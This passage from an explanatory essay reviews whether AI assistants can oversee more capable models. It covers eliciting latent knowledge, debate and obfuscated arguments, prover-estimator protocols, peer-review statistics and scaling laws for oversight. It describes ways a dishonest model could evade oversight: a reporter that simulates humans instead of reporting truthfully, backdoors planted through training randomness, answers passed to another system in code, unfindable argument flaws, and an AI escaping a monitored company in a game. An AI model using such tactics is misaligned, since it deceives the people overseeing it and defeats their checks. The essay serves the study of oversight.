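Christiano's earlier post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives a more everyday example. An AI system buys a stock because it has inferred a coming merger from signs of long talks between the companies' executives. Christiano would like it to tell its owner about both the merger and the talks. But if its work already requires it to predict people, it can reuse its machinery for doing so to predict how a person would answer the question. To report its own beliefs, it might have to build new machinery that translates them into words. He writes that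 many machine learning researchers he has talked to are optimistic about alignment because they expect to find some way to get honest answers from smart enough models. Later experiments have tried to measure how much information models leave out of their answers.

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to plain questions of fact that people already understand. They count a network as knowing a fact, roughly, if something in its computation tracks that fact and thereby helps it do its task. They do not define this formally because the network fairly obviously has the information in all the failures they discuss.

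### Attempts to get the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a kind of game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. A counterexample therefore shows only that a method offers no guarantee, not that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that simple training would produce an honest reporter.

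A trusted person could provide better labels by operating the vault, trying to fool other people, and then labeling the results using knowledge that the camera doesn't show. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator might exploit one that an observer doesn't check. This is the informed oversight problem with people in both roles, and here the operator's inside knowledge helps. A reporter that imitates the observer would get some answers wrong in training. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses would get them right, though it would still miss an attack that depends on physics no person understands.

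AI assistants could teach people that physics. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assume that recursive reward modeling and similar schemes work as well as anyone could hope, and that the assistants honestly explain whatever they find. Even so, gradient descent may acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than any process that people can follow. A future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost much less to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. With the same budget, the policy could learn things that the assistants had not been able to explain to anyone. This is a more serious objection to Leike's argument than the art example, because it applies even if the assistants are trustworthy.

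Other proposals add a penalty meant to fall more heavily on the human simulator. A complexity penalty would count against the simulator because it has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But that model stays the same size however large the network becomes, while the translator's job may keep growing. If the network represents the world as atoms, the translator has to work out from the atoms how many people are in the room. Beyond some point the translator is more complex than the simulator, and the penalty favors the simulator. This complicates the capability-match claim, because an assistant built into the policy shares every improvement in the policy's understanding, but the same improvements may make it harder to learn to report honestly than to report what people expect.

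Christiano and colleagues have more hope for a penalty on computing time. The translator can reuse inferences that the network has already made, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning from the video. If that reasoning is easy enough in the training examples, the simulator may still be faster, but they could not rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would give the translator a lasting advantage. They also suggest comparing answers across many inputs. A reporter that mentions tampering where it is obvious, but denies it in an almost identical scene where it is invisible, is probably simulating a person. A dishonest reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent, though they describe their argument for this as far from conclusive.

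In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, including 32 prizes for proposals that overcame every counterexample ARC had listed by then. ARC had already considered most of the approaches, and it described new counterexamples to the main kinds of winning proposal.

One winning proposal relies on the fact that a simulator's answers can change abruptly. Suppose a robber puts up a screen that shows the camera a film of the diamond. He takes one second to put it up in the first attempt, half a second in the next, and so on, until in the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so a translator would describe them in almost the same way, but a simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe." The developer could therefore penalize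 a reporter whose answers change a lot when the network's internal state changes only a little. ARC's counterexample is a network that stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly, even though the world it describes is very different, so the penalty would fall on the honest reporter.

Another group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with some task, reasoning that true answers carry the most useful information. But a dishonest reporter could pass information to the second system in code, through its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers can block the simplest codes, and ARC had to make further pessimistic assumptions for the counterexample to still work.

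This is limited progress. The dishonest reporter now needs more elaborate tricks, but ARC did not find a method that is safe in every case in any of the main families of proposals. Nobody had shown that such a method is impossible either, and in the 2021 report Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50 percent.

Christiano and colleagues also say that if they had to supervise a powerful system without a solution, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that gives an alarming answer no person would have given is probably not simulating a person. This precaution needs only one honest reporter, but it stops working if anyone trains the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of variety.

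ARC thinks that people who expect alignment to go well in practice tend to rely on one of two hopes. The first is that it will be easy to get even very capable systems to report honestly. The second is that people can avoid the problem for a while by training only weaker systems, with methods such as recursive reward modeling, and then use those systems to help solve it. Leike's automated researcher of roughly human ability fits the second hope. ARC looked for a method that works however capable the system becomes, because it feared that a method that works at human level might fail soon afterwards and leave too little time to find another.

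## The view that equal capability is not enough

Leike and Christiano differ over how to give an assistant the policy's knowledge and how to get it to report what it knows. Other critics hold that even if developers manage both, the assistant could still miss flaws in the policy's work, because some flaws are much easier to make than to find. If they are right, premise 3 is false, and sharing more between the two models will not make it true.

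### Making a flaw and finding it

One machine picks the primes 89 and 97 and multiplies them in a single step to get 8,633. An identical machine receives only the product and has to recover the primes. If it tries dividing by each prime in turn, it succeeds on the 24th, 89. With four-digit primes, the first machine still does one multiplication, but the second may need more than a thousand divisions. Faster methods exist, but no published one is fast enough for very large numbers on an ordinary computer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes, where checking a proposed answer takes a split second but finding one is practically impossible.

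Suppose people ask for a product of two primes and count it as flawed if the smaller prime ends in 9. Someone who multiplies 89 by 97 to get 8,633 knows the product is flawed. An equally capable checker has to factor the number to find out, which it cannot do if the number has 1,000 digits. Even the weak version of the capability-match claim fails here, because the policy has information about the flaw that the assistant lacks.

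People often cite factoring as evidence for the opposite view, that checking is easier than producing. This is true when the task is to find the factors of a number, since a checker given 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633 only has to multiply them. But checking is harder when the task is to supply a product whose factors have some property, because the producer can pick suitable factors and multiply them, while the checker has to factor the product.

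The computer science conjecture that P ≠ NP supports Leike less than it seems to. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he cites the widespread belief that it is true, which implies that solutions to a large class of problems are easier to check than to find. But NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If the conjecture is true, some of these problems are hard to solve, but this leaves open how many of the tasks people want AI to do belong to the class.

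Leike himself lists exceptions, where evaluating something is harder than producing it. It is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. He adds that inputs built by an adversary may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. In his example from alignment research, an adversary can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training. An evaluator who does not know this would miss an important flaw when reading a malicious system's training code.

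Matched capability helps somewhat against this backdoor. An assistant with as much knowledge as the policy can presumably recognize the risk of such attacks, and it could advise people to take their random numbers from a source the policy does not control. But it might still be unable to tell whether a particular set of random numbers contains a backdoor.

A similar point applies to programs that halt. It is easy to write a program that eventually halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. A common answer is that a user who can't tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for another. This works well when difficult cases turn up by accident, but less well when the programs' author is looking for ones that seem clear and are not.

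### Arguments with an error that nobody can locate

In the factoring example, the maker knows exactly what is wrong. In a stranger case, both models know that a conclusion is false, but neither can say where the argument for it fails. This case came up in research on debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One splits its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one of these to dispute, and they continue until they reach a claim that the judge can check directly. If the honest debater can always pick a false claim, the judge can settle a very large argument by checking a small part of it.

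In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates in which people played the debaters and the judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

They illustrate it with a very large number, but 8,633 will do. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2 to the power p − 1 by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Here, however,

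$$2^{8632}\equiv 7020 \pmod{8633}$$

so 8,633 is not prime. The calculation takes 13 squarings and a few doublings, and the remainder 7,020 gives no obvious hint of 89 or 97. Now a dishonest debater argues that 8,633 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 46 and none from 47 to 92. (If it had factors, one of them would have to be below 93.) The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false but has to search for a factor to find out which. At this size the search is trivial. For a number of 617 digits, the test takes about 2,000 squarings, and the search is hopeless.

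A discriminator built from the honest debater's model could correctly flag the argument as flawed, but a critic built from the same model could not identify a specific flaw. The honest debater can still present its own proof, but the dishonest debater can reply that this proof must also contain a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that testing is easy and factoring is hard. They were more worried by the physics questions they were studying, which involved icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for every one of them. Their method is to pick a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely if it is wrong, argue that it supports the answer, and repeat.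 If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, ten of them are all true only one time in 1,024. The dishonest debater therefore almost always has at least one false sub-claim to base the argument on, but does not know which.

Honest arguments are often long too, and a single error can invalidate them. Suppose a judge has two 100-step arguments, one sound and one with a single false step, and checks ten random steps in each. Nine times out of ten, all the checked steps in both arguments will be correct. For each argument, one debater says it is sound and the other says there is an error somewhere in it.

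Barnes and Christiano attribute this to how experts know things. A physicist may reach an answer quickly, using concepts and instincts from long experience. An argument that a layperson could follow step by step has a different structure, and the physicist's instincts may not help find an error in it. Two copies of a model would share those instincts, so copying the model does not help. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough that someone could search it for a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

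The evidence consists of worked examples in one subject, with human debaters. Barnes has since become somewhat more open to the possibility that the problem is rare. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she called it "definitely plausible" that her recipe does not work for arbitrary claims. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

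### The cost of rejecting unproven work

Leike does not think any of this is a serious obstacle. He thinks recursive reward modeling could easily handle the primality example, because people can learn how the test works and accept its result as sufficient evidence. When the policy cannot justify its work, he applies his rule that people should reject it. He thinks even a large disadvantage from doing so might not matter much in alignment research, since an automated researcher does not have to compete in a market. In comments collected under the title *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, he says he does not really understand why the obfuscated arguments problem changed so many people's minds so much.

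Adopting the rule means abandoning the original argument's conclusion, because the assistant now only has to notice that a justification is missing. That may be enough for many purposes.

An obfuscated argument comes with evidence, because it has a hundred steps and almost any step the judge checks is correct. To reject it, people would have to reject all arguments of that form, including the sound ones. Suppose the policy produces 100 long arguments, of which 80 are sound and 20 contain an error that nobody can locate. People can accept all of them and get 20 false conclusions, or reject all of them and lose 80 true ones. The assistant may well know which 20 conclusions are false, as the honest debater did, but people would have to trust it without being able to check, which critiques were meant to make unnecessary.

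### Letting the opponent be unsure

One way to avoid the problem is to make the debaters write out every step of the argument in a form that people can judge. For a program, that would mean documenting how and why each piece works. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) gives protocols of this kind in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be too long for an AI system to produce even when the system's own computation is short.

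*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short form of debate but changes the opponent's job. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims. An estimator, Bob, states how likely each one is to be true, but does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that claim next. She earns a reward when Bob's estimates in one round contradict his estimate in the round before, provided she predicted the direction of the error. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

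Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about one point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so hiding a flaw she cannot find herself earns her almost nothing.

The guarantee compares what Alice earns by honesty and by dishonesty. Let d be the number of rounds and ρ a measure of how fragile her arguments are. If she answers honestly, and her arguments meet the conditions below, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on almost every question. Whatever strategy she adopts, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to

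$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}]\le\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. An Alice who answers a third of the questions wrongly therefore earns roughly a third less than an honest one.

The main condition is stability, which means that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being different from what Alice says, the main claim has a probability of at most ρε of changing. Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the main claim is that a majority do. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100. Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim she uses. If she has only a fragile argument for a true answer, she loses, because the protocol cannot distinguish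 it from a fragile argument for a false one. The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing by violating it.

This result still assumes matched capability. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not, Irving answered that the setting gives both the same heuristics, as when they are the same model or similar models. He thinks Alice should be unable to hide things from Bob if they are similar and Bob can also see her thoughts or context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expects her to find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

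Bob also needs more computation than Alice. The amount he needs grows as q times 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. The exponential factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice can present only a few claims at a time.

Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but nobody knows how many important questions meet this condition. Barnes admired the formal work but did not think it solved her original examples, since it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for mathematical steps and debate for the fuzzier claims. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong on any particular one. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by describing a procedure that would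 need the true answers to run, but it does not show that training would find him. An early version of the main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers found and fixed before joining the paper as authors.

### Work since then

The same three researchers, with Brown-Cohen, have since removed some of these limits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob a simpler choice. He can either show that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses at once, or pick one of her smaller claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure.

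Suppose Alice argues that most papers in a field support some statistical assumption because two thirds of them do. If there is no majority, her claims about at least a quarter of those supporting papers must be false, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching a false claim by checking one at random. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, one false claim is enough to overturn her conclusion. Bob would have to check all 50, and the protocol lets him reject the argument as too fragile.

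When Alice's answer is false, Bob has a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ of catching her in a debate of d rounds, whatever she does. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is a chance of at least 1 in 1,024 per debate, so a few thousand debates will almost certainly expose her. If each claim splits into 99 others, checking everything would require examining 9.5 billion claims. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

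Bob needs to know only how Alice's conclusion depends on her claims, not which of them are false. Li and colleagues contrast this with the original theory of debate, in which he had to identify the flawed claims, and note that doing so may be far harder than making them. They also prove that any method that treats people as a black box, learning from them only by asking questions, needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgments. They leave open whether Bob could get past this limit by using his ability to solve the same problems as Alice. So for arguments that depend on every step, nobody has yet shown that an equally capable opponent reduces the number of human judgments needed.

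Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar limit without using an opposing model. They object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. In their protocols, a single untrusted model proves its answer to a verifier, who makes only a few spot checks. One version requires that the answer stay the same when a small fraction of the human judgments behind it are wrong. Asking several people and taking the majority answer could ensure this in some cases. Another version drops this condition but requires the source of the judgments to have a special algebraic structure, which a database can be given but human judgment probably lacks.

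In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with prover-estimator debate. The prover and estimator started from the same small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and debated answers to questions about long passages. Larger models judged the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent with no clear upward trend, the prover's rewards were mostly negative, and the prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not clearly learn either.

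Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, and say it is not just a matter of scale. Their experiment cannot settle that, because their models were very weak by 2026 standards and could barely play the game or split a claim into relevant parts. It does illustrate a gap in the proof, which is that a good estimator can exist without training finding it.

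### The human at the end of the chain

All of these methods end with human judgment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two prominent critics of plans to hand alignment research to AI, object that a chain of AI graders still ends with a person who must tell good grading from bad. Someone who cannot program may be unable to tell whether a program is secure. They can hire a reviewer, but then they need to know whether the reviewer is competent or merely convincing, and hiring someone to review the reviewer leaves them with the same problem. Non-experts may not even know which questions to ask. A more capable assistant does not necessarily help, because it may be better both at finding flaws and at convincing people it has found them when it hasn't.

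Debate offers a partial answer, because the human judge does not have to grade the whole exchange. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dispute about a large change to a program that narrows to one function, then to a call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. This helps when a dispute comes down to a simple fact and the judge can trust the rules that narrowed the dispute to that fact.

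The mathematics cannot show that people judge those last claims correctly, because it treats human judgment as the standard of truth. A commenter on the 2025 post, Charlie Steiner, imagined people who always find claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice writes the claims and picks which one to pursue, so she could exploit this bias. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and can make the scheme unsafe even if training works perfectly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate conditions for success.

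In his forum comments, Leike strongly agrees with part of the objection, that people will eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written alignment proposals from ones that only look good. But he distinguishes the claim that proposals are easier to evaluate than to write from the much stronger claim that people would recognize every good proposal, or at least never accept a bad one. He adds that avoiding bad proposals matters far more than recognizing all the good ones.

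One comment in the same exchange uses invented numbers to show how demanding that is. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A system that picked at random among the promising ones would be right once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Human review would then contribute very little, and success would depend almost entirely on how the system chooses its proposals. A system that is trying to be correct might do well, but people would be trusting its aims more than their own review.

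Leike also argues that if evaluation is no easier than generation, human alignment researchers would struggle too, because someone who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it was worth using. Wei Dai, another participant, thinks it is more likely that people would be convinced too easily, by informal arguments with hidden flaws. He thinks the history of philosophy and cryptography shows this tendency. People could learn to distrust their first impression and keep looking for mistakes, but he asks how they would know when it was safe to stop and "hit the run button."

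Leike's answer depends on the subject. He thinks it is hard to make false claims about mathematics, algorithms or experimental data that are both persuasive and difficult to refute. He is less optimistic about philosophy. He is not sure that evaluating it is always easier than generating it, and he can easily imagine an AI system writing a charismatic manifesto that few people could rebut.

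## The view that the assistant need not match the policy

If judging is much easier than producing, an assistant as capable as the policy is helpful but not essential. Leike defends at length the claim that judging is easier, and critics and supporters have since tried to find out how much less capable than the policy an assistant could be before oversight fails.

### Where judging is easier

In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike takes his examples from very different fields. Spectators who could never play professional soccer can see which team is winning. He thinks this must be true of any sport worth watching, because a large audience has to be able to follow what only the best players can do. Buyers can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build one. Companies spend far less effort assessing employees than the employees spend on their jobs. If those assessments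 contained no information, companies that skipped them would do better than those that did them.

In most of these cases, a weak judge does well because the rules of a game or experience with a product help. Soccer has a scoreboard, and a buyer can use a phone for a week. Leike's own counterexample is the market for nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or even the ingredients on the label. Buyers would need a laboratory to find out, so the market is full of poor products. An assistant that has to review a program without running it also lacks that kind of help.

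The formal version of the claim comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. If the points are 20 towns, there can be about 60 quadrillion round trips to consider, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Checking a proposed trip only requires confirming that it visits each town once and that the 20 roads it uses exist, so a person could supervise a supercomputer on this task by hand, however large the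 difference in ability.

The example shows that the slack, the amount by which an overseer can be less capable than the policy and still do its job, can be very large. Many tasks are not like the one in the example, though, and some are harder to check than to do.

### What peer review shows

Research is a more relevant example, because Leike wants AI systems to do alignment research. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and that its four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet when two committees independently reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept 77 percent of them. Leike considers this an incredibly high rate for such a small share of the effort.

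The 77 percent figure comes from the 2021 conference. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers. Each committee accepted about 23 percent of the papers, and two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have agreed 65 percent of the time. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than chance would predict. The 77 percent also includes 118 papers that were counted as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the agreement rate is 73 percent.

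Leike also says that the committees agreed 94 percent of the time about which papers deserved a talk or a special mention. One committee chose 29 such papers and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Two committees that picked so few papers at random would also have agreed about 94 percent of the time, because both would have left nearly all the papers off their lists.

Many papers were borderline, so some of the disagreement has little to do with how hard the reviewers worked. When co-authors ranked their joint papers, they disagreed about a third of the time, although they had presumably spent far longer on those papers than any reviewer. More reviewing will therefore probably not produce agreement.

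Agreement is also different from correctness. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that accept papers based on their number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but not correct. Cortes and Lawrence had run the first version of the experiment in 2014, and seven years later they compared the reviewers' scores with citations. They found no correlation for accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Identifying poor work is the more important skill for an overseer that mainly has to reject it, although citations measure a paper's influence rather than its correctness.

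The evidence on outright errors is less encouraging. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the committees' leaders to compare the two sets of reviews for papers on which the committees had disagreed. For some papers, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. These mistakes were presumably accidental, so reviewers might miss more of them when an author is trying to hide them.

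The reviewers were researchers in the same field, and many could probably have written papers like the ones they judged. The experiment therefore supports the claim that judging takes much less time than producing, but it does not test whether a less capable judge would do as well.

### Adding a critic to the analogy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extends the comparison with NP, which involves a judge but no assistant. If people can do a task themselves, a model can learn from their examples, which corresponds to P. If they can only recognize a good result, a model can learn from their judgments, which corresponds to NP. If they cannot reliably do even that, a second model can point out flaws.

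Suppose someone asks for the best place to take a vacation, and Alice proposes Alaska. The person cannot tell whether a better place exists, but Bob can, and he suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person has to consider only the destinations that the debaters bring up.

A debate with one proposal x and one reply y corresponds to the formula ∃x∀y. φ(x, y), which Leike and colleagues later used for recursive reward modeling. Each further reply adds another quantifier. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of replies can grow polynomially with the size of the question, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect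 play in Go with a limited number of turns.

Counting primes shows how such a debate works. There are 172 primes below 1,024. If Alice says there are 173, she must also give a wrong count for either the lower or the upper half of the range. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half in two, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime.

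Bob, however, has to know which half is wrong each time, so he must be able to count primes about as well as Alice. The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. Under the theorem, the judge can be far weaker than the policy, but the critic cannot. The same is true in Irving and colleagues' example of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level. A novice cannot tell whether one of its moves is good, but if another copy of AlphaZero plays the countermoves, the novice can watch the game to the end and count the score. If an amateur supplied the countermoves, AlphaZero could play a bad move and still win.

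One can write the effect of a weaker critic into the formula. If the assistant can find only the critiques in some set C, then a proposal x passes whenever

$$\forall y\in C.\ \varphi(x,y)$$

A flawed proposal passes evaluation if every critique that would defeat it lies outside C. But the assistant needs to find only one good critique for each flawed output that the policy is likely to produce. A program with a serious bug, for example, may fail on many inputs, and finding any one of them exposes the bug. The assistant can miss the most critiques when a flaw shows up in many places, and the fewest when only one clever critique would reveal it.

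Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show that the judge has to read very little. Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation with a million steps, this comes to about 23 bits, or yes-or-no symbols. More generally, for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. Here too the debaters are all-powerful, but when Alice has written out every step, a fairly simple critic could do Bob's job by checking the million steps one at a time.

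Irving and colleagues warn that these results are only analogies. They say debate assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," and they treat whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question.

### A weak critic of a stronger model

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can help a more capable model. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic does not have to solve the problem. It might only suggest that a condition is missing or that the strong model should check a boundary case.

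They paired Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, with a critic of 3.8 billion, and Qwen3, which has 8 billion, with a critic of 1.7 billion. The table gives the percentage of questions that the strong model answered correctly, first alone and then with the critic. In the last column, a question counts as solved if any of 16 answers is right.

| Task | Strong model | One answer | Sixteen answers |
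| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | Phi-4 | 50.5 → 52.0 | 83.8 → 90.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4 | 61.6 → 72.1 | 77.8 → 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3 | 71.7 → 75.0 | 86.7 → 90.0 |

The mathematics result is the clearest case of a weak critic with a stronger model, since the critic could solve only 40 percent of the problems alone. But there were only 60 problems, so the improvement for single answers amounts to two more correct solutions. The gains with 16 answers are hard to count as oversight, because someone would still have to know which of the 16 was right. A critique that only made the model change its answer more often could also raise the 16-answer score.

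It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from what the critics wrote. The strong model working alone did not get to revise its answers, and Jin and colleagues did not test it with its own critiques. They did test the worst critiques they could find. Where possible, they chose one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and gave it to the strong model with all 16 of its answers. This eliminated the gain on the science questions. On the instruction-following task, the model still reached 88.0 percent, compared with 77.8 percent alone, so much of the improvement on that task may come from having a second try.

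Jin and colleagues then used the critiques to train the strong model to answer without a critique as it would have with one. Because bad critiques do harm, they first kept only critiques that were relevant and useful and led to a correct revised answer. Checking correctness requires an outside source of truth, such as an answer key, which people would not have for the tasks that make oversight difficult. The training results are therefore evidence about a weak critic combined with knowledge of the right answers. Average accuracy on the instruction-following task rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent. On a separate set of science questions, with smaller models, it rose from 38.2 to a peak of 42.7 percent but fell to 39.3 percent by the end.

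In all these experiments, the strong model was also trying to get the answer right. A cooperative model may need only a vague hint to find and fix a mistake, because it can draw on its own knowledge. The same hint is much less useful to a person deciding whether to trust an output, especially if the policy is trying to hide the flaw.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied that adversarial situation. They had 14 models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess and gave each model one rating as a Guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H. The Guard's chance of winning is

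$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

There were four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, the Guard judges which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious fault in a working program and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

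In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis. In Debate and Wargames it hardly helped the Houdinis at all. In Backdoor Code it helped the Houdinis more, because more capable models were better at writing backdoors that worked. But these models were not noticeably better at deception, since the Guards detected working backdoors about as often whether a strong or a weak model had written them.

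Engels and colleagues fitted lines to these ratings and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin. Success generally declined further at larger gaps.

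These are extrapolations from an experiment in which the models' Arena ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. The Houdinis were ordinary models instructed to deceive, and people could often see the backdoors at a glance. A model trained to deceive might do better, and so might a Guard trained to catch it.

The approach is still useful, because it makes it possible to say what slack is. Suppose that both kinds of rating rise in a straight line with general ability g, with intercepts a and slopes m. If the Guard has ability g and the Houdini is ahead by Δ, the Guard wins more than half the games as long as

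$$m_H\,\Delta \;<\; (a_G-a_H)+(m_G-m_H)\,g$$

The right-hand side is the slack, the Guard's lead over an equally capable Houdini. The left-hand side is what the Houdini gains from being more capable. If both slopes are 1 and the Guard's lead is 200 points, the Guard wins 76 percent of games against an equally capable Houdini, 50 percent against one that is 200 points more capable and 24 percent against one that is 400 points more capable.

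Because of the last term on the right, the slack can change from one generation of models to the next. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini's slope is steeper, so the slack shrinks as both sides improve. If the lines continued, even a perfectly matched Guard would eventually lose more often than it won. In the other three games the slack grows, which would let an assistant fall further behind.

Developers could also divide a large gap into smaller steps with intermediate overseers, as in recursive reward modeling. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and smaller steps can help only if the Guard already has a lead between equals. If that lead is 400 points, again with slopes of 1, a single step across a gap of 400 succeeds 50 percent of the time, while two steps of 200 both succeed 58 percent of the time. If the Guard has no lead, the single step succeeds 9 percent of the time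 and the two steps both succeed only 6 percent of the time.

### Teams of weaker agents

Another way to make up for a weaker assistant is to use many of them. In 2023 Christiano remarked that Leike's case for recursive reward modeling relies on claims about offense and defense between teams of weak agents and strong agents. If 20 weak critics each have an independent 10 percent chance of noticing a flaw, at least one will notice it about 88 percent of the time. But a larger team will not help if the flaw depends on an idea that none of them can grasp, and critics built from the same model may well miss the same things.

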